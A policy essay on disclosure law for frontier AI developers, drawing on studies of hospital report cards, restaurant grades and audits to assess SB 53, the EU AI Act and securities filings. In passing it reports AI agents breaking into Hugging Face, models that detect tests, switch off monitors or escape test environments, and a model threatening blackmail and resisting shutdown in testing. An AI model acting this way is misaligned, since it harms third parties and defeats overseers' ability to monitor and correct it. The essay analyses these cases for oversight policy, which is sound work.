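New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on patient outcomes after heart bypass surgery. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) point out in *Is More Information Better?* that such cards could help patients choose, but could also give doctors and hospitals a reason to turn away difficult cases.

Dranove and colleagues studied the effects of report cards using national data on elderly Medicare patients at risk of heart surgery. They found that the cards improved the matching of patients with hospitals but also led providers to select their patients. Hospitals performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill people. According to a University of Bristol summary of the study, they gave these patients less effective treatments that the cards did not cover. The cards led to more spending on care and worse health, particularly for sicker patients.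 Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards had made patients worse off, at least in the short run.

Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients. Eighty are fairly healthy and have a 2% chance of dying after a bypass, while 20 are severely ill and have a 12% chance. If she operates on everyone, 4 patients die on average, and her published death rate is 4%. If she operates only on the healthier 80, her published rate halves to 2%. But if the other 20 have a 20% chance of dying without the operation, the average number of deaths among her 100 patients rises from 4 to 5.6.

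Adjusting the published rate for how ill the patients were would reduce her incentive to do this but not remove it, because a doctor can often see from things the data don't record that a patient is a bad risk.

### Health plans and competition

A disclosure rule is less necessary if competition already leads firms to reveal their quality. Jin tested whether it does in a 2005 study, *Competition and Disclosure Incentives*, of American health maintenance organizations, which provide care through their own networks of doctors. Since 1991, these organizations had been able to ask an independent body, the National Committee for Quality Assurance, to assess and report their quality. Many did not take part, and on average the organizations had less incentive to disclose where competition was strongest.

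Jin's explanation is that plans use disclosure to set themselves apart. If one plan has proved that it is excellent and charges a high price, an equally good rival that proves the same thing will look identical to customers, and the two will have to compete on price. The rival may do better by staying silent and selling a cheaper plan to people who care mostly about cost, so its silence does not show that it is bad. Places with many competing plans may also differ from places with few in other ways, so comparing them gives weaker evidence than a sudden change in the law would.

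Leslie doubted that the restaurant result would carry over to health plans, even if grades were compulsory. He argued that some people want the cheapest plan and others the best care, so one grade would not mean the same to everyone (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Plans might also change their practices to score well on criteria that did not suit their members.

Buyers of AI models differ in similar ways. A developer whose rival is known for safety might prefer to be known for low prices or few refusals, even if its own safety results were good.

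### What makes a compulsory measure hard to game

The rules worked best when readers could understand the measure at a glance and use it while choosing, and when a firm could improve its figure only by improving its product.

| Disclosure | What readers see | Who can act on it | How the figure can improve when the product does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad dressing labels | Grams of fat | Shoppers | Hardly at all, since anyone can test a bottle |
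| Restaurant cards | A, B or C | Diners | Inspectors round scores up |
| Bypass report cards | Patients' outcomes | Patients | Hospitals avoid the sickest patients |
| AI capability tests | Scores that depend on the method | Specialists, officials and a few customers | The developer chooses the model, the test or the scoring rule |

Where customers see the information also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure* describes a project with Yelp, a restaurant review site, and the city of San Francisco. Showing hygiene scores on the site cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others, and an alert about the worst ones cut it by a further 9%. Restaurants that received an alert were also less likely to get a second one. Few customers see a system card when they choose an AI model, and system cards contain nothing as simple as a letter grade.

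A simple grade creates pressure on scores near a cutoff. A restaurant scoring 89 gained a lot from one more point, but after it reached 90, further points gained it nothing. Thresholds such as OpenAI's High and Critical create the same pressure, particularly for an evaluator who hopes to be invited back. The problem also appeared outside Los Angeles. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, and the Transparency Policy Project reports that his research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York.

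Jin and Leslie could detect lenient scoring because so many scores clustered at 90. There are only about nine leading AI developers, so a few lenient judgements would not produce a similar pattern.

The surgeons' response is a more serious problem for AI. They improved their figures by moving hard cases to treatments that nobody was measuring. A developer that had to publish tests only for released models could keep its most dangerous model for internal use. If the rule covered only frontier models, the developer could decide that a new model didn't qualify. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. OpenAI may have been right, but a rule that lets developers decide which models it covers is easy to avoid.

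Inspectors also have to worry that staff wash their hands only while someone is watching. Jin and Leslie therefore looked at faults in the building, which a restaurant cannot fix just for an inspection. A model that can detect tests poses the same problem. The closest equivalent to building faults is evidence from the model's ordinary work, provided that it cannot detect when it is being monitored.

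Some AI measures are more like the restaurant grade than others. The share of known jailbreaks that succeed against a model is a single number that outsiders can measure again after release, and a business that offers the model to its own customers has a reason to care about it. A test for hidden reasoning has none of these advantages. However, a developer could lower the jailbreak success rate by blocking the known prompts without making the model more resistant to new ones.

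### Harm that is rare and falls on strangers

None of these cases involves rare, catastrophic harm to third parties. Golan and colleagues found that compulsory food labels are usually better at informing buyers than at reducing harm to the environment or to other people's health. That is a reason to expect less from customers' reactions to an AI disclosure law, though officials, investors and staff could still react.

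Researchers would also struggle to tell whether such a law had worked. From 1995 to 1999, Los Angeles County had 309 to 431 hospital admissions for foodborne illness a year, and even with that many cases, a careful study reached a wrong conclusion because of an outbreak. When planning a randomized trial of restaurant grading around Seattle, Ho and colleagues found that admissions varied so much that even a 20% fall would be hard to detect.

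Catastrophes would provide far less data. If the chance of one were 1% a year, a law that cut the risk by a fifth would lower the expected number in a decade from 0.10 to 0.08, a change far too small to detect. Better test results would not prove that the law had reduced the risk. In Los Angeles, the measure the rule targeted improved, but it took 16 years for anyone to show that the evidence of better health was unsound.

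## Choosing what a disclosure law should require

The rules on food labels and restaurant grades gave people information about risks to themselves. An AI disclosure law also has to deal with tests that nobody has run, reports that outsiders cannot check, and harm to people who never chose the product. No single requirement solves all three problems, and solving one can make another worse.

### A duty to disclose what the firm knows

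Suppose again that 100 firms each sell one product, which is equally likely to cause its buyer either no harm or $10 of harm. A test costs a firm between $0 and $6.67, with an average of $3.33. The table compares three rules.

| Rule | Firms that test | Products proved safe | Products the public knows are harmful | Bad results kept secret | Total cost of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 50 | 25 | 0 | 25 | $83 |
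| Disclosure duty alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0 |
| Testing duty and disclosure duty | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | $333 |

As before, a disclosure duty alone stops all testing. The duty is more useful when a firm learns of a danger without testing for it. For example, if a company traces a break-in to a developer's model and tells the developer, the developer then has evidence that it must disclose.

One objection is that developers facing penalties for mistakes may have lawyers write reports with sentences such as "the model could present risks in some circumstances", which is uninformative because it is true of every model. A law can limit this by requiring test details in a fixed form, such as the name of each test, the number of runs, the score and the scoring rule. Kolt and colleagues also suggest a safe harbour, which would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting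 scheme. The safe harbour should cover only the act of reporting, because if it also covered the harm, a developer could avoid liability for a danger by reporting it.

American developers might also argue that a disclosure duty violates the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Perault's *AI Model Facts*, an article for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, explains that courts mainly accept compulsory commercial statements that are "purely factual and uncontroversial" and not unduly burdensome. It cites two cases in which a federal appeals court ruled against Californian laws. The law in *NetChoice v. Bonta* made companies assess the risk that children would see harmful material online, and the law in *X Corp. v. Bonta* made social media companies report twice a year on how they moderated content. The court in *NetChoice* held that the First Amendment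 also limits requirements to report only to the government.

This objection is stronger against a rule that makes developers predict future dangers, which requires an opinion, than against one that makes them publish a test score. Perault himself accepts that a law could perhaps require results on well-established benchmarks. A court might still find a test for dangerous capabilities controversial, since experts disagree about how to interpret such tests. A drafter can put facts and forecasts in separate clauses, so that the requirement to disclose facts can survive if a court strikes down the requirement to make forecasts.

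### A duty to run listed tests

Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly control what firms find out, it should also make them disclose it, because a duty to disclose could no longer discourage testing. In practice, regulators know too little to write a complete list of tests. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and do not require them to test how long brake cables last. Mattress makers must test how a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not for longer, and they need not check whether the smoke is poisonous.

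AI changes quickly, so a list of tests in a statute would soon be out of date. The statute could instead name the harms that matter and let an agency choose the tests and revise them every few months. The agency should also specify how to run the tests. Otherwise a developer could comply by testing a weaker version of its model, or by giving the model too little time to succeed.

Testing every product costs $333 in the example, four times as much as voluntary testing. Polinsky and Shavell point out that an agency usually can't see each firm's testing costs. If it could, it might excuse the firms with expensive tests.

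Perault worries most about startups, which may have no lawyers and could face different rules in each of the 50 states. The concern is reasonable, because much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size. A $3 million set of tests would use 30% of a $10 million budget but only 0.03% of a $10 billion one. A single national standard would help, and so would Perault's proposal to exempt startups that adapt another company's model from the original developer's duties.

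A drafter should base exemptions on what a model can do rather than on the size of its developer. An attack that shuts down a hospital's computers harms patients just as much if the attacker used a small company's model. If a small company builds a dangerous model, the government could pay to test it.

Perault would prefer a short fact sheet listing the model's release date, training data cutoff, supported languages, the developer's headquarters location, links to its terms of service, and perhaps some benchmark scores. The sheet would cost little to produce and would be useful to customers. But only the benchmark scores might help an official work out whether the model could break into a computer network.

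### A duty to declare which tests were not run

A list of tests always has gaps, and a law can make developers reveal them. There is a precedent in medicine, where drug companies used to publish the trials that went well and leave out the rest. According to Sense about Science's *The AllTrials Campaign*, new British transparency rules for trials of medicines came into force on 28 April 2026. A public register lets outsiders see that a trial exists even if the company never publishes the result.

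*Trials, Tricks and Transparency* analyses disclosure rules with a model of selective reporting. It finds that a compulsory register of trials is enough to make all results public, even if publishing them is voluntary, because unraveling works once outsiders know that a trial took place. But the register also reduces what companies gain from trials, so they run fewer.

In the example, a register alone would stop all testing, just as an auditor's certificate that a firm had not tested would.

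The declaration therefore needs a consequence. A regulator could treat every undeclared or untested risk as if testing had found the worst result. The same assumption by buyers led 75 of the 100 firms to test. A declaration also takes little effort to write, which limits the burden on startups, and is almost purely factual, which helps it withstand a First Amendment challenge.

### Independent audits

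An audit lets outsiders believe a report they cannot check themselves, if the auditor has a reason to be honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with industrial plants in India. Under the existing system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the government's limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, when the true figure was 59%.

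A pass was therefore almost no evidence that a plant was within the limit. Out of every 100 plants, auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A pass lowered the chance that a plant was over the limit from 59% to 56% at best. When Duflo and colleagues gave some auditors better incentives, those auditors reported more truthfully and the plants they audited cut their pollution.

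The experiment is good evidence that the auditor's incentives matter, because it compared the two systems directly. Judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke from a chimney, though, so auditors of AI developers could more easily be lenient without saying anything clearly false. A law could have the regulator assign auditors to developers at random, pay them from a common fund, and send a second auditor to recheck some of their work.

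Because an audit that only confirms which tests took place can discourage testing, audits work best alongside a testing duty.

### Power to act when strangers bear the harm

Now suppose the $10 of harm falls on strangers. Buyers pay $20 for every product, whatever its test result, so no firm tests voluntarily. If a law makes all 100 firms test and publish, everyone learns which 50 products are harmful, but all 100 still sell for $20. The firms have spent $333 on tests, and strangers still suffer $500 of harm.

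Publication could still help if strangers could protect themselves, or if staff or investors objected. Otherwise, it helps only if someone has the power to act on the report. Suppose a firm can repair a fault for $2, but only after a test has found it. No firm would choose to make the repair, because it doesn't raise the firm's price. A regulator who can order repairs would remove the $500 of harm at a cost of $100 for repairs and $333 for tests, leaving society $67 better off.

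If a repair cost $4, the same policy would lose $33. Testing duties are therefore hard to justify for small risks, but the cost of a test matters much less when the harm could reach billions of dollars.

The regulator needs more than legal power. Kolt and colleagues say that officials who receive reports should also be able to keep them secure, understand them, and act impartially, and that governments will have to develop these abilities. Until they do, a company could file an accurate report on a dangerous model without anyone competent reading it.

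### Liability as an alternative

Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes no matter how careful it was, so it has a reason to learn how dangerous its product is even if nobody orders it to test.

In the example, a test has an even chance of finding a fault, and repairing the fault for $2 saves the firm $10 in damages, so the test is worth $4 to the firm. Under liability, 60 firms run the test, and the 40 whose tests cost more than $4 accept the risk. Society gains $120, compared with $67 when a regulator makes every firm test. Liability does better because each firm knows the cost of its own test, and the regulator does not.

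Strict liability also makes a bad test result less dangerous to the firm in court, because victims do not have to prove that the firm knew of the risk. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it was careless, so a written record of what it knew could decide the case.

Liability works less well when the damage exceeds what the firm can pay. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, observes that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 accident as if it cost $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the company can lose only its $100 million. If the firms in the example could pay no more than $4 each, a test would be worth $1 and only 15 would run it. If they could pay no more than $2, none would.

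The negligence rule works somewhat better here. Suppose a developer has $100 million, and an $8 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 10% to 5%. Under strict liability, the safeguard reduces the developer's expected payout by 5% of $100 million, or $5 million, so the developer doesn't install it. Under negligence, a developer that installs the safeguard isn't liable at all, which saves it 10% of $100 million, or $10 million, so it installs the safeguard. But a court has to know which safeguards a careful developer would use, which is difficult when the technology is new.

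A law could also make developers buy insurance. They may not buy enough voluntarily, because someone with $30,000 who insures against $100,000 of liability spends 70% of the premium on damages he couldn't have paid anyway. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, finds that compulsory insurance tends to improve safety if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and weakens the incentive to be careful if they can't. Requiring firms to hold insurance or a minimum amount of assets can also keep out firms with little money, including some that ought to be in business, so the objection about startups applies here too.

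Liability also works only if victims sue. A hospital may never learn which model an attacker used, and some harms are spread across so many people that none has enough reason to go to court. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, bases the choice between liability and regulation on four things: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether firms could pay, whether victims would sue, and what each system costs to run. Developers usually know more about their models than officials do, which favours liability. For the worst harms from AI, the risks that firms couldn't pay and that victims wouldn't sue favour regulation. Shavell's *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, published the same year, concludes that using both together is generally best.

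When the people harmed are a firm's customers, liability can reduce the need for a disclosure duty. Daughety and Reinganum study a firm that can either pay to prove its product is safe or let customers infer safety from the price. If the firm pays for little of the harm, a safe product costs more to supply than an unsafe one, and the firm signals safety with a high price. Fewer people then buy the safe product, so compulsory disclosure may help. If the firm pays for much of the harm, a safe product can cost less to supply, and the firm typically signals safety with a low price. More people then buy it, and disclosure would make society worse off even if it were free.

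### Lighter penalties for firms that report themselves

Developers know about many incidents that a regulator would struggle to discover. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analyse how to encourage people to report their own violations.

Suppose a regulator detects 10% of unreported incidents and fines the developer $50 million for each one it detects. An unreported incident then costs the developer $5 million on average. If the fine for a self-reported incident is slightly less than $5 million, the developer will report it. Incidents still cost the developer about as much as before, so it has nearly the same reason to prevent them. Kaplow and Shavell point out that the regulator saves the expense of detecting the incidents that developers report, and that developers pay a known amount instead of risking a much larger one.

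A developer can report only the incidents it knows about. A developer that has not read its logs expects to pay about $5 million per incident whether or not it searches them, so it has little reason to search. If the fine for unreported incidents rose to $80 million, an unreported incident would cost $8 million on average, and the developer would save $3 million on each one it found and reported.

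The scheme also depends on a reasonable chance of detection. If a model switches off a monitor inside its developer's own network, the regulator might have only a 1% chance of finding out. The fine would then have to be $500 million to make a $5 million charge attractive, and many developers couldn't pay it. Protecting employees who report such incidents would raise the chance of detection and allow a smaller fine.

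### Confidential reports

Confidential reports to a regulator avoid most of the harm of revealing details to attackers and rivals. Under the scheme Kolt and colleagues propose, an incident report would describe the hazardous use of a model but leave out how the developer built it. Other developers could receive a version without the company's name, although they might guess it from the tests described. Cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies could each receive the reports in their own field.

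The danger of misuse is a good reason to withhold the method of an attack, but rarely a reason to withhold whether a model passed a test. A law could require developers to publish the result of each listed test and send the prompts, code and transcripts to the regulator. The regulator would need strong security because attackers would want those files.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to judge the regulator. The public cannot tell whether an official ignored an alarming report or never received one. The regulator could publish the number of reports it received, their general subjects, and what it did about them.

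### What each instrument fixes

The table shows how each instrument affects the six conditions that unraveling needs. A dash means little or no effect.

| Instrument | Outsiders can check | Disclosure is cheap | Outsiders know evidence exists | Firms look for evidence | Firms gain from safety | Readers understand silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure duty | – | Forces disclosure despite the cost | Helps, if enforced | Worsens | – | Helps |
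| Testing duty | – | Adds costs | Fixes, for listed tests | Fixes, for listed tests | – | Helps |
| Declaration of untested risks | – | Adds little | Fixes | Worsens, unless gaps count as dangers | – | Helps |
| Independent audit | Fixes, if the auditor is independent | Protects secrets but adds fees | Fixes | Can worsen | – | Helps |
| Liability to third parties | – | Can worsen | – | Fixes, up to what firms can pay | Fixes, up to what firms can pay | – |
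| Lighter penalties for self-reporting | – | Helps | Helps | Helps, if other fines are high enough | – | – |
| Confidential reports | Regulator only | Helps | Regulator only | – | Helps, if the regulator can act | Regulator only |

### The order in which to decide

A drafter should start with who bears the harm, because that determines whether publication can work by itself. If customers bear it and can understand the published figure, publication may be enough. If strangers bear it, the law needs liability, a regulator with power to act, or both. The law can rely mainly on liability for harms that a victim could trace and a developer could pay for. A catastrophe requires a regulator, because nobody could collect the damages afterwards.

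Lawmakers must next decide what developers have to find out. A disclosure duty is enough for dangers that developers will learn about anyway. For other dangers, the law needs to make developers test for them and declare what they have not tested, and it needs to treat anything untested as dangerous. Lawmakers have to settle this before they decide what must be published, because a strict publication rule without a testing duty could lead developers to test less and so have less to publish.

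Decisions about who checks the results and who sees them should come only after that. The auditor's independence matters more than the length of the report. Results should be public, except where the developer can explain how a particular detail would help an attacker or a rival. The regulator should still see that detail.

Penalties come after that, because the right fine depends on how likely the auditors and the regulator are to catch a developer that says nothing. The drafter can then set the capability level at which the duties begin and the date by which the agency must revise its list of tests.

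## Judging what the laws in force change

By late 2026 frontier developers were subject to American state laws, the European Union's AI Act, and, if they had sold shares to the public, securities law. Officials had also made demands not based on any statute. We can compare these rules by asking whether each requires developers to test or only to disclose, who checks the reports, who reads them, what triggers a report, and what a developer loses by staying silent.

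| Rule | Must developers test? | Who checks | Who reads the reports | What triggers an incident report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Only as they promise to | The Attorney General, if he suspects a violation | The public, but only officials for incidents | Mainly injury, death or catastrophe | $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | Yes, for the most powerful models | The EU's AI Office | Mainly the AI Office | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or rights | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
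| US securities law | No | Courts and the securities regulator | Anyone | Importance to investors | Investors' losses, plus fines |
| Federal voluntary practices | No | Nobody | Federal agencies | An agent breaks its controls, or nearly does | None |

New York and Illinois have laws built on the Californian model, which the table leaves out.

### California's published promises

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, a guide by the law firm Fisher Phillips, groups the duties into three. Large developers must publish a safety framework and update it every year. Before releasing a model, developers must publish a transparency report that gives the model's release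 date, languages and intended uses, and summarizes their assessments of its catastrophic risks. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

According to an analysis for the California Legislature, the law sets no particular standard for the documents. It only requires developers to explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A developer could therefore comply by stating that it does not test for a particular risk. That would help readers see the gaps in testing, but the law does not treat an untested model as dangerous.

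The law does make some testing compulsory, because a large developer can be fined for not running the tests it promised in its published framework. But the developer writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer that worries about fines therefore has a reason to promise less.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Grossman thought a ban on lying would be enough if sellers could prove their quality for free. But enforcing the ban requires someone to find the lie. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, an earlier version of the bill required independent audits from 2030. Lawmakers removed that requirement, which would have helped most with finding lies.

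Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $81 billion at the end of October, so the largest fine equals about six and a half minutes of its sales. If the state had a 10% chance of noticing a missing report, the maximum fine would cost a company that stayed silent $100,000 on average. The fine alone would not persuade a company to disclose a bad result if it expected the loss of trust to cost it $10 million, though it might also fear the publicity if the state caught it.

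Incident reports go to officials, and CalMatters (2025) reported that the public cannot obtain them through records requests and that even the governor and legislators may receive versions with trade secrets removed. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also requires developers to send the state confidential summaries of "any assessments" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These are due every three months by default, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. A developer that had made no assessment would have nothing to summarise, although it might be breaking its own framework by not making one.

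### Why the attack on Hugging Face fell below the threshold

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: somebody steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and a person is hurt, a developer loses control of a model and a person is hurt, or a catastrophic risk comes true. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that shows catastrophic risk is materially higher.

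The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face injured nobody. At a hearing on 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the news site Mission Local. Only the fourth category could have applied. It requires an incident to show a materially higher risk, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

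Lawmakers chose the narrow definition, which limits reports of hacking to cases of physical harm (Winshell, 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Its sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, said Newsom should have signed the earlier bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

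A reporting rule that is triggered only by harm gives officials little warning. Suppose models break out of their test environments 100 times and one of those incidents injures someone. The state would get one report, after the injury, and learn nothing from the other 99 incidents, which could have shown how to prevent it. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses, and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends that developers preserve specified data and make it easier to work out whose agent did what.

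OpenAI itself asked California for a wider law that August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted developers to be required to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. SB 53 mostly lacks a requirement to look for such conduct, and one might have led Anthropic to find the January intrusion in its logs sooner. The request put OpenAI at relatively little disadvantage, since the public already knew about its own incident and the rule would also bind rivals that had said nothing.

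### Shorter deadlines in New York and audits in Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and announced that it would give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the law. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

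The false police tip shows what the shorter deadline could change. Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering it. If both laws had covered the incident, a report at that point would have met California's deadline but missed New York's by six days. Neither deadline would have made Anthropic find the tip sooner, and neither applies to incidents outside the definition.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual audits from 2028. Lawmakers dropped the audit requirement from California's plan. A yearly audit will come too late for customers if the developer replaces the model within months, but the prospect of an audit could still deter false statements. The audits' value will depend on who chooses and pays the auditor, as it did for the Indian factories.

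### Europe's duty to test

The EU's AI Act comes closest to combining a testing duty with a disclosure duty. It applies extra rules to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including attempts to make it misbehave, and then assess and reduce the risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could impose fines from August 2026.

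A developer therefore can't avoid a bad result by declining to look. It can still choose tests that reveal little, because the Act does not list the tests to run. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can ask for more information or evaluate a model itself.

Developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses has to show compliance another way. A developer that signs the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model before putting it on the market. It also uses independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or it can't find anyone qualified. The deadline for a first incident report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for several other harms.

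The public sees much less than the AI Office does because, under the code, developers need to publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks. The duties also apply to models on the European market, so a model that a developer uses only for its own research can fall outside them.

The penalty is far larger than California's. For a company with annual revenue of $81 billion, 3% would be about $2.4 billion. Even with a 1% chance of detection, the expected penalty would be $24 million, more than the $10 million in lost trust from the earlier example.

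OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack. But GovAI points out that the EU rules do not require an independent investigation after an incident, or make developers routinely share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

### The first year of SB 53

There is very little evidence of what SB 53 has achieved. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will contain only anonymised information. Until then, outsiders will not know whether developers have filed many reports or none.

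According to GovAI, the incidents of 2026 became public through researchers, government evaluators, the affected companies and the developers' own statements, not through the reporting laws. Officials may still have learned of other incidents from reports those laws require.

The fullest study so far is *Trust but Verify* by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. They describe SB 53 as a response to a dilemma: a government that acts early may lock in bad policies, while one that waits may leave people exposed. The law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and relies on public bodies to check it. They support this approach but find the checking underdeveloped. They call on California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government receives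 enough information about serious incidents.

The Carnegie study is mainly a guide to implementing the law, and it treats basic questions as open, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. Its authors know the subject well, but not all of them are detached from it, since one now works at Anthropic and another at the California office that receives the incident reports.

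A better test would compare developers' reports from before and after January 2026. No such comparison seems to exist, and the available examples are only weak evidence of an effect. In 2025 Google and xAI released leading models without a model card and published one weeks later. SB 53 would now make that a violation for a covered model. By 2026 critics were complaining more about what the cards left out, such as xAI's missing data on AI research. We would expect this shift from a law that requires a report but sets no standard for its contents. But Europe's duties had begun five months before SB 53 took effect, and the criticism in 2025 may have been enough to cause the shift by itself.

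Recent cards also cover internal use in more depth, and the GPT-6.2 card has a whole chapter on it. SB 53 may have contributed by making developers prepare such assessments for the state, but it did not require OpenAI to publish that chapter. There is also no good evidence that reports have lost information. Lawyers could respond to the ban on misleading statements by making cards vaguer, and a researcher could check for this by counting how many claims in each card come with a number and a method.

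### What companies owe investors

A company that sells shares to the public also has to tell investors about its material risks. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. To decide whether a possible event is material, American courts weigh how likely it is against how much it would matter to the company.

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion learns of a 5% chance that its model will help someone do $10 billion of damage to strangers. The expected harm is $500 million. If victims could trace and recover only 2% of their losses, the developer's expected cost would be $10 million, or 0.001% of its value, and it could reasonably conclude that investors would not care. A fault that harmed no one but delayed a product and lost $30 billion in sales would be material.

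A danger to the public can be material if it threatens the company with lawsuits, new rules or a loss of customers. But materiality leaves out losses outside the company, including what a shareholder such as a pension fund would lose on its other investments.

Securities law also permits more silence than it first appears to. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a central part of the main anti-fraud rule lets investors sue over a half-truth, meaning a statement that misleads because of what it omits, but not over pure silence. The cybersecurity incident rule, which has a deadline of four business days, defines an incident by the threat to the company's own systems and data. If a developer's model broke into somebody else's network, the rule might not apply even if investors cared a great deal.

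The law is stricter about a registration statement, the document that a company files before it first offers shares to the public. Buyers can sue if the company left out a material fact that the rules required, without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic (2026) sold 980 million shares, including some from existing holders, at $83 each. Damages cannot exceed the offering price, about $81 billion in total. A real claim is unlikely to come near that figure, but the threat is still far larger than California's $1 million.

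### Anthropic's filing beside its system cards

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, has 335 pages, 93 of them on risk factors. SpaceX's filing had 38 pages on risk factors, according to KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026). Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

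The filing and the cards describe some of the same dangers in very different ways. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the warning that models could "resist shutdown" or resort to "blackmail" to keep operating. Investors learn from the filing that such behaviour could damage the business, but not which model is most prone to it or how a tester provoked it. The card for Claude Opus 4 provides those details, naming the model that threatened blackmail and describing the test in which it did so, but gives no estimate of the cost.

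Warnings about what "could" happen are about as uninformative as the vague statements in the model cards that Chae and colleagues studied. Companies include them because a warning makes it harder for investors to claim later that they were misled. Companies usually have the opposite motive when they write a system card, since customers may read it for reassurance. For example, the card for Claude Opus 4.8 put alignment risk at "very low". That rating can be consistent with the filing, which looks ahead to future models, but someone who read only the card would get a different impression of the company from someone who read only the filing.

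Some of the filing is more specific. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, it cites a September 2025 attempt by a Chinese state-sponsored group to use Claude Code against about 30 targets. The filing also acknowledges that customer checks vary with how people access the models. Companies have a legal reason to disclose incidents like the attempted attack, because American courts have sometimes found it misleading to present a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened.

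The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that the company played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal business. This is plausible, because a company can emphasise different truths to different audiences. Anthropic's promise that it might hold back models "even when it costs us" would reassure someone worried about safety more than someone buying shares.

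Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing counts harm to other people only where it might become a cost to Anthropic. The filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti compared it with a register of 103 AI risks that he helped compile, so he has an interest in the register's approach, but such an omission is expected when companies are required to disclose only what is material to investors. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement". Anthropic could include one in the statement that Delaware law periodically requires from it, as a public benefit corporation, on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Chakravorti finds that its statements so far describe effort more than results.

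Investors may also be unable to do much with what they learn. The founders control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside shareholders can sell but cannot outvote them. The filing contained 93 pages of warnings, but buyers still paid more than the expected range of $70 to $78 a share. Perhaps investors already knew most of what it disclosed, or perhaps they thought the likely profits outweighed their share of the danger.

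### Demands with no statute behind them

In October 2026 the White House's Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately but named no penalty. Hoefer recounts that at its first formal meeting the force assigned Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, to design a process for reporting them. The government can punish a company without a new law, as the Pentagon showed in February when it threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A developer might therefore comply out of fear, but one that sells little to the government has less to lose.

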